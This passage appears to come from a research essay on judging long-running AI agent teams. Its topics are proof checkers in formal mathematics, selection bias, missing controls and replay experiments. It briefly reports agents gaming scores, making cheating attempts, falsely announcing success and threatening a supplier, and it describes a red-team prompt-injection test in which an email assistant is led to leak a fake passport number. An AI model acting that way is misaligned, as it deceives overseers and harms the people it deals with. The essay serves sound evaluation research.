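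*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes a 24-day run in which dozens of agents translated a proof of about 15,000 pages into a form a computer can check. The proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetries. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a similar 11-day project on Fermat's Last Theorem.

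In all three cases, a proof checker verified the result. This program accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so an agent cannot end the search by wrongly announcing success. Proving a different theorem does not count either, so the agents gain nothing by drifting to an easier problem. The book-sorting agent, by contrast, could raise its score by making groups that nobody could use.

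A checker also lets agents build on one another's work safely. A long proof breaks down into smaller statements, and once the checker has accepted a proof of one, other agents can use that statement without reading the failed attempts behind it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant, since the checker only tests the proof against the statement as written.

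None of this keeps an individual agent on course. Suppose each of 10,000 independent agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a proof and otherwise drifts or repeats itself. The chance that at least one succeeds is still above 99.99%. Real agents share work and are not independent, but the example shows why a group's success is weak evidence of how long each member can hold a goal.

People also supplied some of the direction. Axiom's staff directed its agents, which had an existing proof to follow. In the Navier–Stokes case, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. It is therefore uncertain how much of the search the agents did themselves.

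Some red-teaming objectives allow an equally exact check. In one Google test from the *Gemini 2.5* report, an attack succeeded if an email assistant sent the attacker a made-up passport number, which a program can search for. Such a check rules out most false successes. But unlike a mathematician, who needs only one proof, a red team tries to find every kind of attack, and no such check can certify that it has.

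### Missing comparisons

Published accounts favour striking runs. Backlund and Petersson print excerpts from some of their shortest and worst runs, which make derailment memorable but give little evidence of how often it happens. A company has more reason to announce an 88-hour run that solved a famous problem than one that produced nothing. Counts such as 39 cheating attempts out of 1,601 are more informative than any single story, if the detector is reliable.

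Most of the runs also lack a comparison. Chandran and colleagues say that written instructions made repeated tests less common, but they do not report a matching run without the instructions. Google did not compare its Pokémon agent with one that had the same position in the game and a shorter history, so it is hard to tell whether the long history or an unusually difficult stretch of the game caused the agent's behavior.

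Several causes of an agent's performance usually change together. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues describe separating the model's contribution from that of the surrounding software as a major open problem, because the same model can complete longer tasks with better software. Final scores do not separate these contributions, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, also examines how agents perform at individual sites and how their performance changes over time.

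Simulations let researchers test a suspected cause afterwards. They could save a vending run just before the agent starts threatening its supplier, then restart it many times with each of three versions of the context: the full history, the history without the alarmed messages, and only a short statement of the facts. If the threats returned mainly with the full history, the history would be the likely cause. A red team could do the same with a stalled attacker if it can reset the target to the same state each time.
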